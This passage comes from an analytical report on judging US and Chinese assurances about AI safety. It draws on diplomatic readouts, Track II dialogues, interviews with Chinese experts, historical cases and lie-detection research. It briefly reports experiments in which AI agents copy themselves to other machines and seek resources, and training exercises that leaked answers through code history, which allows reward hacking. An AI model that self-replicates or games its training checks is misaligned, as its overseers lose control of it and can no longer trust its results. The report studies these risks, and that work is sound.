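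According to Xinhua's readout of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi said that the two countries should guard against the risks of AI and ensure that it always stays under human control, much as he had said in July. The readout does not mention a military agreement, the incident channel or a round of talks. "Super intelligence" appears once, in Trump's remarks, where it comes after farm products and energy in a list of areas for cooperation.

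Xi may have agreed to something even though Xinhua did not report it. In 1962, American officials promised to remove the missiles from Turkey and left that promise out of their public account. But Washington had a reason to hide that promise, and it is harder to see why Beijing would hide a pledge that fits what Xi says in public. Bessent may have presented a general remark about human control as a military agreement, or the leaders may have reached an understanding that China's armed forces did not want published. A week later, neither side had explained how the reported agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The Lima statement is firmer because both governments published it.

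### Rules, money and weapons

MIRI could have strengthened its case by citing China's binding rules on AI. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national regulations, and many must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A technical document from February 2024 calls for testing these systems with at least 2,000 questions and lists 31 kinds of risk. However, the first group of risks is content that violates "core socialist values", and the regulations exempt systems not offered to the public. A laboratory could therefore comply while its most capable model misbehaved on the laboratory's own computers. Lu writes that China still imposes only "modest requirements" on the most general models.

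The United States did the reverse. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers of the largest models, which China's rules neglect, to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later. The safety accord he signed with six companies in September 2026 is voluntary. ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when he and Xi agreed on the alert system, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

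Spending gives a rough idea of priorities. In January 2025, Trump hosted the announcement of Stargate, a private plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres. A Chinese state-backed AI fund started the same month with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). Congress gave the US AI Safety Institute about $10 million for 2024. These sums are not strictly comparable, because safety research needs far less hardware and companies pay for much of it. Still, neither government was spending as if safety had to keep pace with capability.

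Neither government has accepted much restraint on military AI. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not always require a person to approve each strike. China attended a 2024 conference on military AI in Seoul but did not join the roughly 60 countries, including the United States, that endorsed the conference's guidelines. At a follow-up meeting in Spain in February 2026, neither country signed. If Bessent has described the Shenzhen understanding correctly, both governments have privately accepted a principle close to ones they would not endorse publicly.

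Judging by their conduct, neither government is indifferent to the risks of AI. China checks what chatbots tell its citizens, and the United States for a time required reports on the most powerful models. But no Chinese or American rule described here would force a laboratory to stop if it could not keep its model under control, the danger Xi named in July.

### Safety talks and the price of chips

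Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Beijing may hope to trade cooperation on safety for looser controls, or at least to make the controls look like the obstacle to cooperation. In Geneva, its delegates complained about the American restrictions. According to Xinhua's readout of the September 2026 talks in Washington, Xi said the two countries should each use their strengths in AI rather than guard against each other. In Chinese official language, that sounds a lot like a reference to export controls.

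China's conduct since September suggests that it wanted more from the talks than chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that negotiators kept chip export controls out of the talks that month, and within a week China had still accepted the incident channel. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the restrictions further and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power, but Xi still repeated his words about human control.

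This is weak evidence against the purely commercial explanation. Suppose a government with a real concern about safety would accept such a channel 80% of the time without getting chips, and one that wanted only chips would accept it 50% of the time, to keep the conversation going. If the two explanations started out equally likely, acceptance would raise the probability that the concern is real to about 62%. It would be stronger evidence if China accepted something it disliked, such as foreign evaluators testing an unreleased model, without getting chips in return.

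It is also uncertain how much Beijing would cooperate on safety in exchange for chips. The best chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent said in November that they had ordered few because China was building its own. He has a reason to say that American policy is working. But if his account of the orders is right, offering more H200s would not get Washington much safety cooperation, though better chips or chipmaking machines might still tempt Beijing.

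Chinese leaders could be sincerely concerned about AI safety without feeling any goodwill towards the United States. The Chinese Communist Party insists on controlling information, companies and the army, so it has its own reasons to fear a technology that nobody controls. That fear could lead to strict rules at home but no limits that Washington could verify, and the party could still want better chips. Arcesati sees the same ambiguity in reports that China might restrict foreign access to its open models. Beijing could do this because it thinks the models are dangerous or because it does not want its know-how to leak.

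### Chinese doubts about Washington

Chinese observers have also compared what Washington says with what it does. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to fear of losing the race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They predicted that the United States would tighten its controls on Chinese AI whatever it said at the summit. Commentators in state media have little freedom to say anything else, but the United States did tighten its controls within two months.

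In April 2023 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, described the American chip export controls as carefully tailored and denied that they were a technology blockade. The Biden administration widened them that October and again in December 2024. American officials could argue that chips had improved and that companies had found ways around the rules. Sullivan may well have meant what he said, but a Chinese official who had planned on the controls staying narrow would still have been wrong.

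Bessent's statements give Beijing more reason for doubt. When he announced the military agreement in an interview, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He insisted that competition had nothing to do with keeping humans in charge of military operations. But to Beijing, the United States looks much as China looks to Washington, like a rival that promises caution while racing to stay ahead. A few days before Shenzhen, a reporter asked Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. Mao replied that nobody should form closed and exclusive circles in AI, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

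Changes of government also make it harder for Beijing to rely on American statements. Biden made the Lima statement two months before he left office, and Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules for AI developers on his first day in office. Xi faces no election, but his assurance about the Spratly Islands showed that a leader who stays in power can still reinterpret his earlier words.

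## Talks and interviews with Chinese AI experts

Official readouts rarely explain why a government holds a position, and readers cannot ask follow-up questions. Foreign scholars, scientists and journalists have therefore questioned Chinese AI experts in closed dialogues, at conferences and on laboratory visits. Most of these experts will not make the decisions they describe, so their answers are useful only if they know the decision-makers' plans or can influence them.

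### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a Track II dialogue on AI and security since October 2019. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dialogue had held 14 rounds by June 2026. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, leads the Tsinghua centre. The American participants include former officials Ryan Hass, who worked on Xi's 2015 state visit, and David Edelman.

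Participants speak only for themselves, so either government can disown whatever they agree on. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), Edelman treats this "total deniability" as an advantage because it lets people explore ideas that officials could not safely raise. The two institutions have published research reports and three studies of AI terminology, but outsiders depend on the participants' accounts for most of what was said.

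Those accounts stress agreement. Edelman says the Chinese side worries about terrorists and other non-state groups using AI to make biological weapons or hack computers. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, writes that many experts on both sides have similar concerns about where AI is heading. A government gives up nothing by expressing a fear of terrorists, and doing so is little evidence of whether it will restrain its own laboratories. Edelman also heard from Beijing that the technology was moving too fast for the government to keep up. That admission is better evidence of candour, since Chinese experts often present their country's AI rules as a strength.

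*Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a May 2026 Geopolitechs essay by a participant in some Track II exchanges, describes more disagreement. The Americans wanted to discuss catastrophic accidents and agents that escape control, while the Chinese were more concerned with chip restrictions, content rules, copyright and model registration. Some Chinese participants asked why the United States should lead the conversation on AI safety when it had no basic federal law on AI. Others suspected that Washington sought limits on a technology only when its own lead was small.

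Hass says that some rounds of the Brookings dialogue seemed to achieve nothing, while others made sudden progress. Someone who attended a single round could easily have come away too gloomy or too hopeful.

### Signed statements and company meetings

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Chinese and Western scientists. One of the main conveners is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The participants publish joint statements under their own names. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on several "red lines", including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) notes that some company representatives also signed.

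A signature shows that someone is willing to support a text in public, but not which proposals the group dropped to reach agreement or how many scientists would have refused to sign.

In January 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere held two confidential meetings with Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023. The Chinese participants it described came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. They may have known a lot about Chinese research, but they could not commit a Chinese company to anything.

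Guest and Williams explain why such meetings tend to avoid the most revealing subjects. A participant might disclose how capable a country's systems are, on purpose to build trust or by accident while describing where its laboratories are investing. Some safety methods also make models more useful, so sharing them can help a rival. Guest and Williams therefore recommend topics such as testing practices, regulation and how accidents could happen. These topics make meetings safer, but a foreign participant can learn a lot about how Chinese laboratories test models without learning what they are about to build.

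### Who was asked

In June 2026 Will Knight, a senior writer at WIRED, attended a large AI conference in Beijing and visited laboratories and companies. His article, *I Met With China's Top AI Experts. They're Freaking Out, Too*, mentions sessions on topics from humanoid robots to models that rewrite their own code. *Eight Days in China* (White, 2026) draws on meetings in three cities in April 2026. White is an executive at the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports conversations with employees of Chinese AI companies. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines what three senior scientists have said and written in public.

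| Account | People it covers | How they came to be included | Who is likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIRED | Conference speakers and staff at laboratories and companies | They attended the conference or received a foreign journalist | People who avoid journalists |
| White | Founders, researchers, engineers and investors | White has built contacts in China over several years | People outside this network |
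| CMLKevin and Sun | Employees of AI companies | The two run a safety community whose students often work at the companies | Employees with no interest in safety |
| Logogram | Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo | They are among the most vocal on safety but less known in the West | Scientists who dismiss the risks or say nothing |

None of these is a random sample, so they cannot show what share of Chinese researchers worry about AI. Many of the conversations in White's account were also private, so readers cannot check them.

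In a WIRED podcast later that summer, Knight said that safety had been a major theme of the conference. The researchers he met feared that hackers would misuse AI agents or that agents would get out of control, and some mentioned that automated trading systems could cause a market crash. But he also found people in China less attached than Americans to building a godlike machine and more interested in making agents reliable, which sounds calmer than the headline of his article. The podcast's most dramatic warning, that AI does not need a "Chernobyl moment", came from a speaker who works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

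CMLKevin and Sun heard more about staffing than about fears. They estimate that each of the main Chinese AI companies has only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. Employees told them that project leaders want senior researchers to work on capabilities, and that companies consider delays too costly. CMLKevin and Sun hope to place their own safety staff inside these companies, so they have a reason to emphasise the shortage. Their account is compatible with Knight's because researchers can be sincerely worried while their managers assign them to other work.

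### Comparing three scientists with their work

Logogram's three scientists have all warned about AI that humans cannot control. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, was writing in 2015 about machines that might surpass the human brain. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He has also said society should invest as much in responding to the risks as in developing AI, though he doubted it would. Yet his academy has not produced much safety research.

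Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, began speaking publicly about safety more recently. Under his "AI-45° Law," safety and capabilities should advance equally, like a line rising at 45 degrees on a graph. His laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. Logogram is more critical of the laboratory's SafeWork-R1 model, which Zhou presents as safe by design but which seems to have had fairly ordinary training.

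Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to talk about risk. But he has warned for years about defects in existing systems, which other scientists can verify more easily than a forecast about superintelligence.

Huang had been worried for longer than Zhou, but his academy did not do more safety research than Zhou's laboratory. Counting their laboratories' papers would have been a better guide to how much safety research each did than knowing how long each man had been worried, and it would not have required an interview.

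### China's AI safety institute

Some of the experts whom foreigners meet most often helped create an official body, which offers a way to test their influence. The China AI Safety and Development Association debuted at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its promoters describe it as China's version of the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced in 2023. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs its history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents.

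The association's leading figures include Yao and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises China's cabinet. Fu Ying announced the launch, although the association's website does not list her. Yao and Xue had been raising the subject inside China as well as abroad. Xue chaired a government advisory body that in 2021 called for AI to remain under human control. Yao said at a conference in Shanghai in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

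In June 2024, several Chinese speakers on a conference panel in Beijing said they liked the idea of a Chinese institute. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then began to compete for the role. At the United Nations that September, Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a slide that mentioned a Chinese network comparable to the foreign institutes. Foreigners who heard the panel or saw the slide had good reason to expect an announcement months before it came.

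They could not have told from this how little the new Chinese association would be able to do. When Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025, it did not appear to have its own staff, research teams or budget. Britain's institute had started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. The association links existing organisations, some of which test models, but it does not seem to test models itself. It advises the government and represents China abroad, and nothing suggests that it can order a company to delay a release. Its website appeared to exist only in English.

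Fu Ying wrote that the association had government support. People who have built an organisation have an obvious reason to say this, but the association's membership supports the claim. It includes research bodies under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which would probably not have joined without approval. Nobody has said publicly which part of the government backed the association.

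Singer and colleagues conclude that the founders are genuinely worried about catastrophe, but that the government probably supported them mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions. The institution's design fits this explanation, since a government that mainly wanted to control its own laboratories would have needed inspectors more than an English website. The scientists had enough influence to get an institution, but this does not show that they can get limits on Chinese companies. As with the Pugwash physicists, their access to leaders is easier to document than their influence over them.

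One of the member organisations and an industry alliance helped to produce a Chinese version of the Seoul safety commitments. Seventeen companies signed it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. But people who wanted faster development also had the leadership's attention. In early 2025, within weeks of DeepSeek releasing a model that rivalled American ones, its chief executive met both the premier and Xi.

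### Selection and censorship

Bias is hard to avoid when foreigners judge Chinese researchers' views from international safety meetings, because the subject of a meeting affects who comes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 of China's 1,000 leading AI researchers are seriously worried about losing control of AI. If 30% of the worried researchers attend these meetings but only 5% of the others do, 60 worried researchers and 40 unworried ones will attend. A foreigner who listened carefully to all of them would conclude that 60% of leading Chinese researchers are worried, when the true figure is 20%. The need for English and foreign contacts probably narrows the group further.

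The experts' agreement with Western colleagues is also less independent than it looks. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, in AI Frontiers, examined more than 60 mainland Chinese media sources that discussed four Western essays. The summaries were generally credible and conveyed the essays' urgency. A Chinese scientist who repeats an American argument may have been persuaded by it, or may only know that foreign visitors like to hear it.

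A sceptical contributor to the online discussion *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* argues that Chinese scientists have learned which words get their papers published in the West. Logogram replies to this kind of suspicion that most of the statements it studied were in Chinese, and that many were speeches given to entirely Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad. Such statements are unlikely to have been meant to deceive foreigners. Logogram acknowledges that some experts may talk about safety to join a global class of farsighted thinkers.

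Political limits are harder to correct for. The Chinese coverage that AI Frontiers studied often avoided discussing competition with the United States and the party's control of AI. In a September 2026 blog post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu compares two possible futures, communism and a world in which a few companies control the best AI. He stops describing communism partway through because he worries it "won't clear the censors".

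According to Logogram, Chinese experts can still speak fairly freely where the party has not settled on a position. A visitor can therefore learn something from a Chinese scientist's views on testing methods or on how soon AI will match humans. But the scientist's silence about whether the army would obey a limit on AI means very little, because someone who expected the army to break the limit could hardly say so to a foreigner.

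### What visitors hope to hear

Visitors also have their own purposes. In *Nathan Goes to China*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast series about a two-week trip, host Nathan Labenz sets out to rebut the argument that America cannot regulate AI because China never will. He may well be right, but evidence of Chinese caution was more useful to him than evidence of recklessness.

An earlier episode, The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, features the head of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety. The episode's introduction suggests that a country putting the AI race above everything else would have bought every American chip on offer, whereas China turned down Nvidia's H20, but it acknowledges that this does not rule out a hidden agenda. China may have refused the chips to build up its own suppliers, which is the reason Bessent later gave for its few H200 orders. Knight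 found that many people were using Huawei's less efficient system because they doubted that Nvidia would remain a reliable supplier.

A visitor's report deserves more weight when it goes against the visitor's hopes. The Geopolitechs essay describes these dialogues as enjoyable and favors continuing them, but still reports that the two sides meant different things by safety and that Chinese analysts distrusted American motives. Knight, by contrast, had the impression that people in China saw competition with America as less zero-sum. A few months later, Liu wrote that he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race" and that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI with everyone. One blog post cannot refute Knight's impression, but in it Liu was explaining his own conduct to Chinese readers.

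### Safety, security and consciousness

Much of the confusion comes from translation. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and the *anquan* assessments in China's 2023 rules on generative AI mainly concern politically sensitive content. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. An American who hears that a company takes *anquan* seriously may think the company tests for runaway agents when it means that it filters banned topics.

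The safety association's English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name puts "development" first. Singer and colleagues think this may reflect a wish to emphasise safety abroad and growth at home.

Technical terms can mislead too. Zhang Bo has warned of catastrophe if AI develops "subjective consciousness". According to Logogram, he probably means a system that has lasting goals, understands its situation and can plan, which is close to what Western researchers fear. An English reader might think he is worried about machines with feelings, so the literal translation makes the two sides seem further apart than they are. The Brookings-Tsinghua work on terminology is useful for this reason, even though it does not address what either government intends.

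### Details that outsiders can check

Outsiders can test some of what visitors hear without having to trust the people who said it. Knight met a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai whose experiments suggest that AI agents will, with a little encouragement, copy themselves to other machines and look for resources. Researchers elsewhere can try to repeat such experiments. CMLKevin and Sun say that when the Chinese company Xiaomi published some of the exercises it uses to train models, two-thirds of them leaked information through the code's change history. Anyone with the files can look for these leaks, and a laboratory that missed them has a weakness in its training, whatever its staff say about safety.

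These details describe current practice, so they are most useful for judging competence. A company could fix every leak and still release a dangerous model because a competitor was about to release one.

### How the forecasts turned out

Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that the leadership's growing concern might lead to regulatory action, and that the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July would be an early test. At the conference, the premier called for a global framework and China announced a worldwide governance plan, but neither put new limits on Chinese laboratories. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that by October 2026 Beijing had also issued a safety framework warning that AI might show a self-accelerating trend. So far, Singer and colleagues' forecast has been more accurate about official statements than about requirements on companies.

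The scientists' warnings foreshadowed a change in the party's language. Zeng and other Chinese experts signed a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI in May 2023. In November 2026 the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that threatened human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in an outlet of such authority. The *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down, and other parts of the state had different priorities. Two months earlier the minister of state security had published an essay on the dangers of AI that focused on social stability and cyberattacks and did not mention extinction (Thorbecke, 2026, *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*).

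The Track II accounts from the spring of 2026 predicted the events of that September fairly well. Xiao had proposed better communication about major AI incidents and joint discussions of safety testing, and the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel. The Geopolitechs essay had described Chinese suspicion that American safety proposals were meant to hold China back. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that when Amodei and others called for a slowdown, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". Anyone who had heard only that experts on both sides shared the same fears would have expected a more favorable response.

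After the May summit, Bessent said official talks could start within four to eight weeks, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, but the first session took place about four months after the summit. Hass's forecast was closer, since he expected only some semblance of progress by the leaders' September meeting. He based it on how governments prepare for summits rather than on anything his Chinese counterparts had told him.

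The experts' statements have been a poorer guide to companies. In the March 2024 statement on red lines, scientists singled out AI that improves itself as a danger. By November 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. This need not break the red line, which allowed self-improvement with human approval, but it suggests that the companies saw self-improvement as an ordinary engineering goal. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that worried Americans, and said that its developers might need to speed up.

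## What separates reliable assurances from unreliable ones

The Chinese scientists who warned about AI were probably sincere, but few of them could know what companies would build next. In several of the older cases, the speaker was either sincere but uninformed or well informed but lying. The table compares the main statements from all nine cases and includes the consequences of a breach that the speaker's side could have foreseen at the time.

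| Statement | Kind | Did the speaker know? | Sincere? | Could outsiders check? | Cost of a breach | Did it predict conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitler: no claims beyond the Sudetenland, 1938 | Private and public | Yes | No | Only once he broke it | Britain's trust | No |
| Shevardnadze: troops will leave Afghanistan, 1987 | Private | Yes | Yes | Yes | American trust | Yes, about five months late |
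| Dobrynin: no long-range missiles in Cuba, 1962 | Private | No | Probably | From the air, after they arrived | A crisis with Washington | No |
| Robert Kennedy: missiles will leave Turkey, 1962 | Private | Yes | Yes | Yes | Moscow could reveal the deal | Yes |
| Soviet physicians: bad meat caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, 1986 | Expert interviews | Some probably did not | Some probably were | Not until 1992 | Evidence of a treaty violation | No |
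| Velikhov: Americans can monitor a Soviet test site, 1986 | Unofficial talks | Yes, after asking his government | Yes | Yes | Embarrassment | Yes, but not during tests |
| Iraq: no banned weapons, 2002 | Official | Saddam's inner circle mostly did | True about weapons, silent about later aims | Yes, slowly | Invasion | Yes for weapons |
| Russia: no plan to attack Ukraine, 2021–22 | Private and official | Putin did, most officials did not | Putin was not | Troops yes, their purpose no | Sanctions | No |
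| Xi: no hacking for trade secrets, 2015 | Official, negotiated | Probably | Unclear | Partly | Sanctions | Partly |
| Xi: no intention to militarise the Spratlys, 2015 | Official | Probably | Unclear | Weapons yes, the meaning of the word no | None announced | No, in the word's usual sense |
| OpenAI: a fifth of its computing power for alignment, 2023 | Official | Presumably | Unclear | No | Bad publicity | Apparently not in the first year |
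| Anthropic: will pause if safeguards are not ready, 2023 | Official | Yes | Probably | Partly | Bad publicity | The company dropped the promise in 2026 |
| US and China: a channel for AI incidents, 2026 | Official | Yes | Unclear | Only if someone uses it | Little | Too early to tell |
| Chinese scientists: AI could escape control, 2023–26 | Unofficial talks and interviews | Their own views, not the state's plans | Mostly, it seems | Some details | Little | Official language better than limits on companies |

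The reliable promises about Afghanistan and Turkey came from honest speakers, Shevardnadze and Robert Kennedy, who knew what their leaders had decided. Each promised a visible act within a set time, which his leader wanted to carry out anyway. Most of the unreliable assurances were promises that something would not happen, which outsiders could disprove only after it had begun. Sincerity alone does not separate reliable assurances from unreliable ones, since Dobrynin probably believed his false assurance, and Iraq's declaration about its weapons was true although its government had lied for years.

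These features tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. For example, a government that has already decided to withdraw its troops can easily name a date.

The table also gives no success rate, because famous cases are not a random sample of assurances. Nobody has counted the routine private assurances that diplomats gave in the same years and then kept or quietly broke. Estimating how often assurances hold requires a list of them compiled without regard to how they turned out.

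### How often states keep alliance promises

Military alliances come closest to providing a list of promises and their outcomes, because the treaties survive and wars show whether allies honor them. Even so, estimates of the share of commitments honored in war range from about a quarter to three-quarters.

| Study | Period | What counted as keeping the promise | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two studies from the 1980s | Up to 1965 | Joining an ally's war | 27% and 23% |
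| Leeds, Long and Mitchell | 1816 to the Second World War | Doing what the treaty required | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, all alliances | 1816–2003 | Doing what the treaty required | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts only | 1816–2003 | Fighting beside the ally | 41% |
| Chiba, Johnson and Leeds | About 200 years | Several definitions | About two-thirds |

Reading the treaties makes the biggest difference to estimates of alliance reliability. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, point out that many alliances apply only against certain enemies or in certain regions, and that many do not require members to fight. The early studies had counted states as unreliable for failing to do things they had never promised. For instance, the United States was allied with Pakistan through the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization but was obliged to act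 only against communist aggression, so the alliance did not apply when Pakistan fought India in 1971.

Reliability also varies by period. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, reviews work by Berkemeier and Fuhrmann that extended the count to 2003. Storm's figures imply that states honoured defence pacts in 36 of 59 tests before 1945 (61%), but in only 6 of 43 afterwards (14%).

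Storm doubts that allies became that much less faithful. In the data, a state kept a defence pact only if it entered the war, meaning it sent at least 1,000 troops or lost at least 100 in battle. During the 1958 crisis over islands held by Taiwan, the US Navy escorted Taiwanese supply ships, but the United States did not join the fighting, so the case is recorded as a broken promise. Yet most American defence treaties require only that each party "act to meet the common danger" in line with its constitution. In 1969 Honduras and El Salvador, both American allies, fought each other. The United States stayed out, which appears in the data as two more violations.

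Wars also test an unusual selection of alliances. Storm calculates that only 19% of the defence pacts in force between 1945 and 2003 faced a test, compared with 53% in the earlier period. An alliance that deters every attacker is never tested, so the tested pacts may be weaker than average. The data also exclude attacks by non-state groups, so they omit the only time NATO has invoked its mutual defence clause, after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

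The newest estimate supports some of this caution. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) also finds lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but traces the low figure for those alliances to a small number of closely related cases. When one war activates a treaty with a dozen signatories, their decisions to stay out are not independent of each other.

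These percentages don't apply directly to a rival's assurances about safety. Allies share interests and make their promises in public, and Leeds writes in Good Authority that a country invests its reputation when it promises publicly. Both factors should make alliance promises more reliable than private assurances to a rival. But alliance promises can also be harder to keep, because they can require going to war, while a laboratory may only need to postpone a product.

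The research is more useful for predicting which promises will fail. Leeds (2003) found in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* that states were more likely to break commitments after their power or policymaking process had changed, and that major powers and non-democracies broke more of them. Respondents to a survey by Cebul and colleagues distrusted powerful states' promises, and the record of major powers supports that distrust.

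The finding about non-democracies is less secure. Nieman and Gibler argue that democracies look like better allies only because they tend to be in peaceful regions, where their commitments are rarely tested. The same caution applies to companies. If a developer has never had to choose between its safety policy and an important launch, its clean record is little evidence of what it would choose.

### How well people detect lies

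The evidence is discouraging for leaders who hope to do better than these averages by meeting a rival in person and judging the individual. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. The judges had no special equipment or training, did not know the speakers, and heard about as many lies as truths. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

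Observers recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, so they mistook the other 53% of lies for the truth. The likelihood ratio of an honest impression is therefore 61/53, or about 1.15. If an observer starts out thinking that a lie and the truth are equally likely, an impression of honesty should raise the estimated probability of truth from 50% to about 54%.

Talking to the speaker seems to make people more trusting but not more accurate. Across the studies, people judged their own conversation partners truthful about 65% of the time, while those who watched someone else's conversation judged the speaker truthful about 56% of the time. Controlled experiments found no significant difference in how well the two groups told lies from truths.

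In 19 studies, police officers, judges, psychiatrists and other professionals judged the same statements as ordinary people and were no better at telling lies from truth. According to *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, individuals differ negligibly in this ability. A minister's reputation as a good judge of character is therefore a poor reason to trust the minister's impression.

The experiments give little support to Holmes's defence of personal diplomacy, at least where it depends on reading faces. People who watched silent video were barely better than chance at detecting lies, while those who read a transcript did about as well as those who could see and hear the speaker, though few experiments made that comparison. The 2020 review *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* concludes that researchers have found no reliable non-verbal sign of lying. Speakers with a strong motive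 to be believed also tended to look more deceptive whether or not they were lying, so even an honest envoy may look deceptive in a crisis.

Most of the judges were students who saw a stranger briefly, whereas heads of government may meet several times and have staff to brief them. Familiarity helps a little. In experiments that tested its effect, judges who had already seen the speaker were right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had not. Lies that the speaker had no time to prepare were also slightly easier to detect, so asking an unexpected question may help more than watching the speaker for longer. But Bond and DePaulo found that even in studies of high-stakes lies, accuracy stayed within a few percentage points of 50%.

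### Motives are more informative than manner

People are far better at telling lies from truths when they know why a speaker might lie. In *Overlooking the Obvious* (2013), Bond, Howard and colleagues asked 32 students to describe a school course they had liked or hated. Each student learned that one answer would let them leave at once, while the other would keep them watching a clock for another 15 minutes. The convenient answer was true for half the students and false for the other half, and all 32 gave it.

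Other students then judged who had lied. Those who saw only the descriptions were right 58% of the time, and those who saw only the instructions about the clock were right 97% of the time. In another experiment, judges who saw the instructions and then a silent video of the speaker were right only 76% of the time. Some of them had disregarded the instructions, which were a perfect clue, and relied on the speaker's face, which was almost no help.

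The experimenters designed the incentive to predict every lie, but real motives are seldom so clear. Gorbachev's government needed relief from military spending, which gave it a reason both to feign restraint and to practise it. Still, the experiment suggests that an official preparing for a summit should spend more time studying what the other side would gain by lying than watching videos of its leader. Bond and colleagues also cite a survey in which people said they had discovered real lies mostly through information from others, confessions and physical evidence, and rarely through the liar's behaviour.

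Observers also disagree about what counts as a convincing signal. For *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran a survey experiment with members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Public commitments and costs incurred in advance each made legislators and the Israeli public see a state as more determined to stand firm. But legislators differed a lot in how credible they found these signals, and the differences were related to their general outlook on foreign policy rather than their military or political experience.

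A government therefore cannot solve the problem by sending only veterans to assess a rival. It could ask people with opposing outlooks to assess the same evidence separately, then look for where they disagree. However, the experiment tested signals of resolve rather than reassurance, and because the scenario was hypothetical, it could not show whose reading was right.

### Interviews and sources

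Political scientists who interview officials have ways to offset some of these weaknesses. Jeffrey Berry warns in *Validity and Reliability Issues in Elite Interviewing* (2002) that interviewees have no duty to be objective and usually have their own purpose in talking. He recommends using several sources and asking interviewees to criticise their own case. An official who will not say that a safety rule is weak may still explain what its opponents say about it.

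Oisín Tansey argues in *Process Tracing and Elite Interviewing* (2007) that researchers who want to reconstruct a decision should seek out the people who took part, partly by asking each interviewee who else was involved, rather than interview a random sample of officials. This works better for past decisions, whose participants may be retired and glad to talk, than for future ones, because the people who know about those have the most reason to keep quiet. A visitor can still ask how the last decision was made, including who could have blocked it and when the technical staff found out, and use the answers to judge who is likely to know about the next one.

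Intelligence services face the same problem with their informants. Many Western services grade the source from A to F and the report separately from 1 to 6, because a source with an excellent record can pass on a falsehood. American analytic standards also require analysts to consider a source's access, motives and possible bias, and the age of the information.

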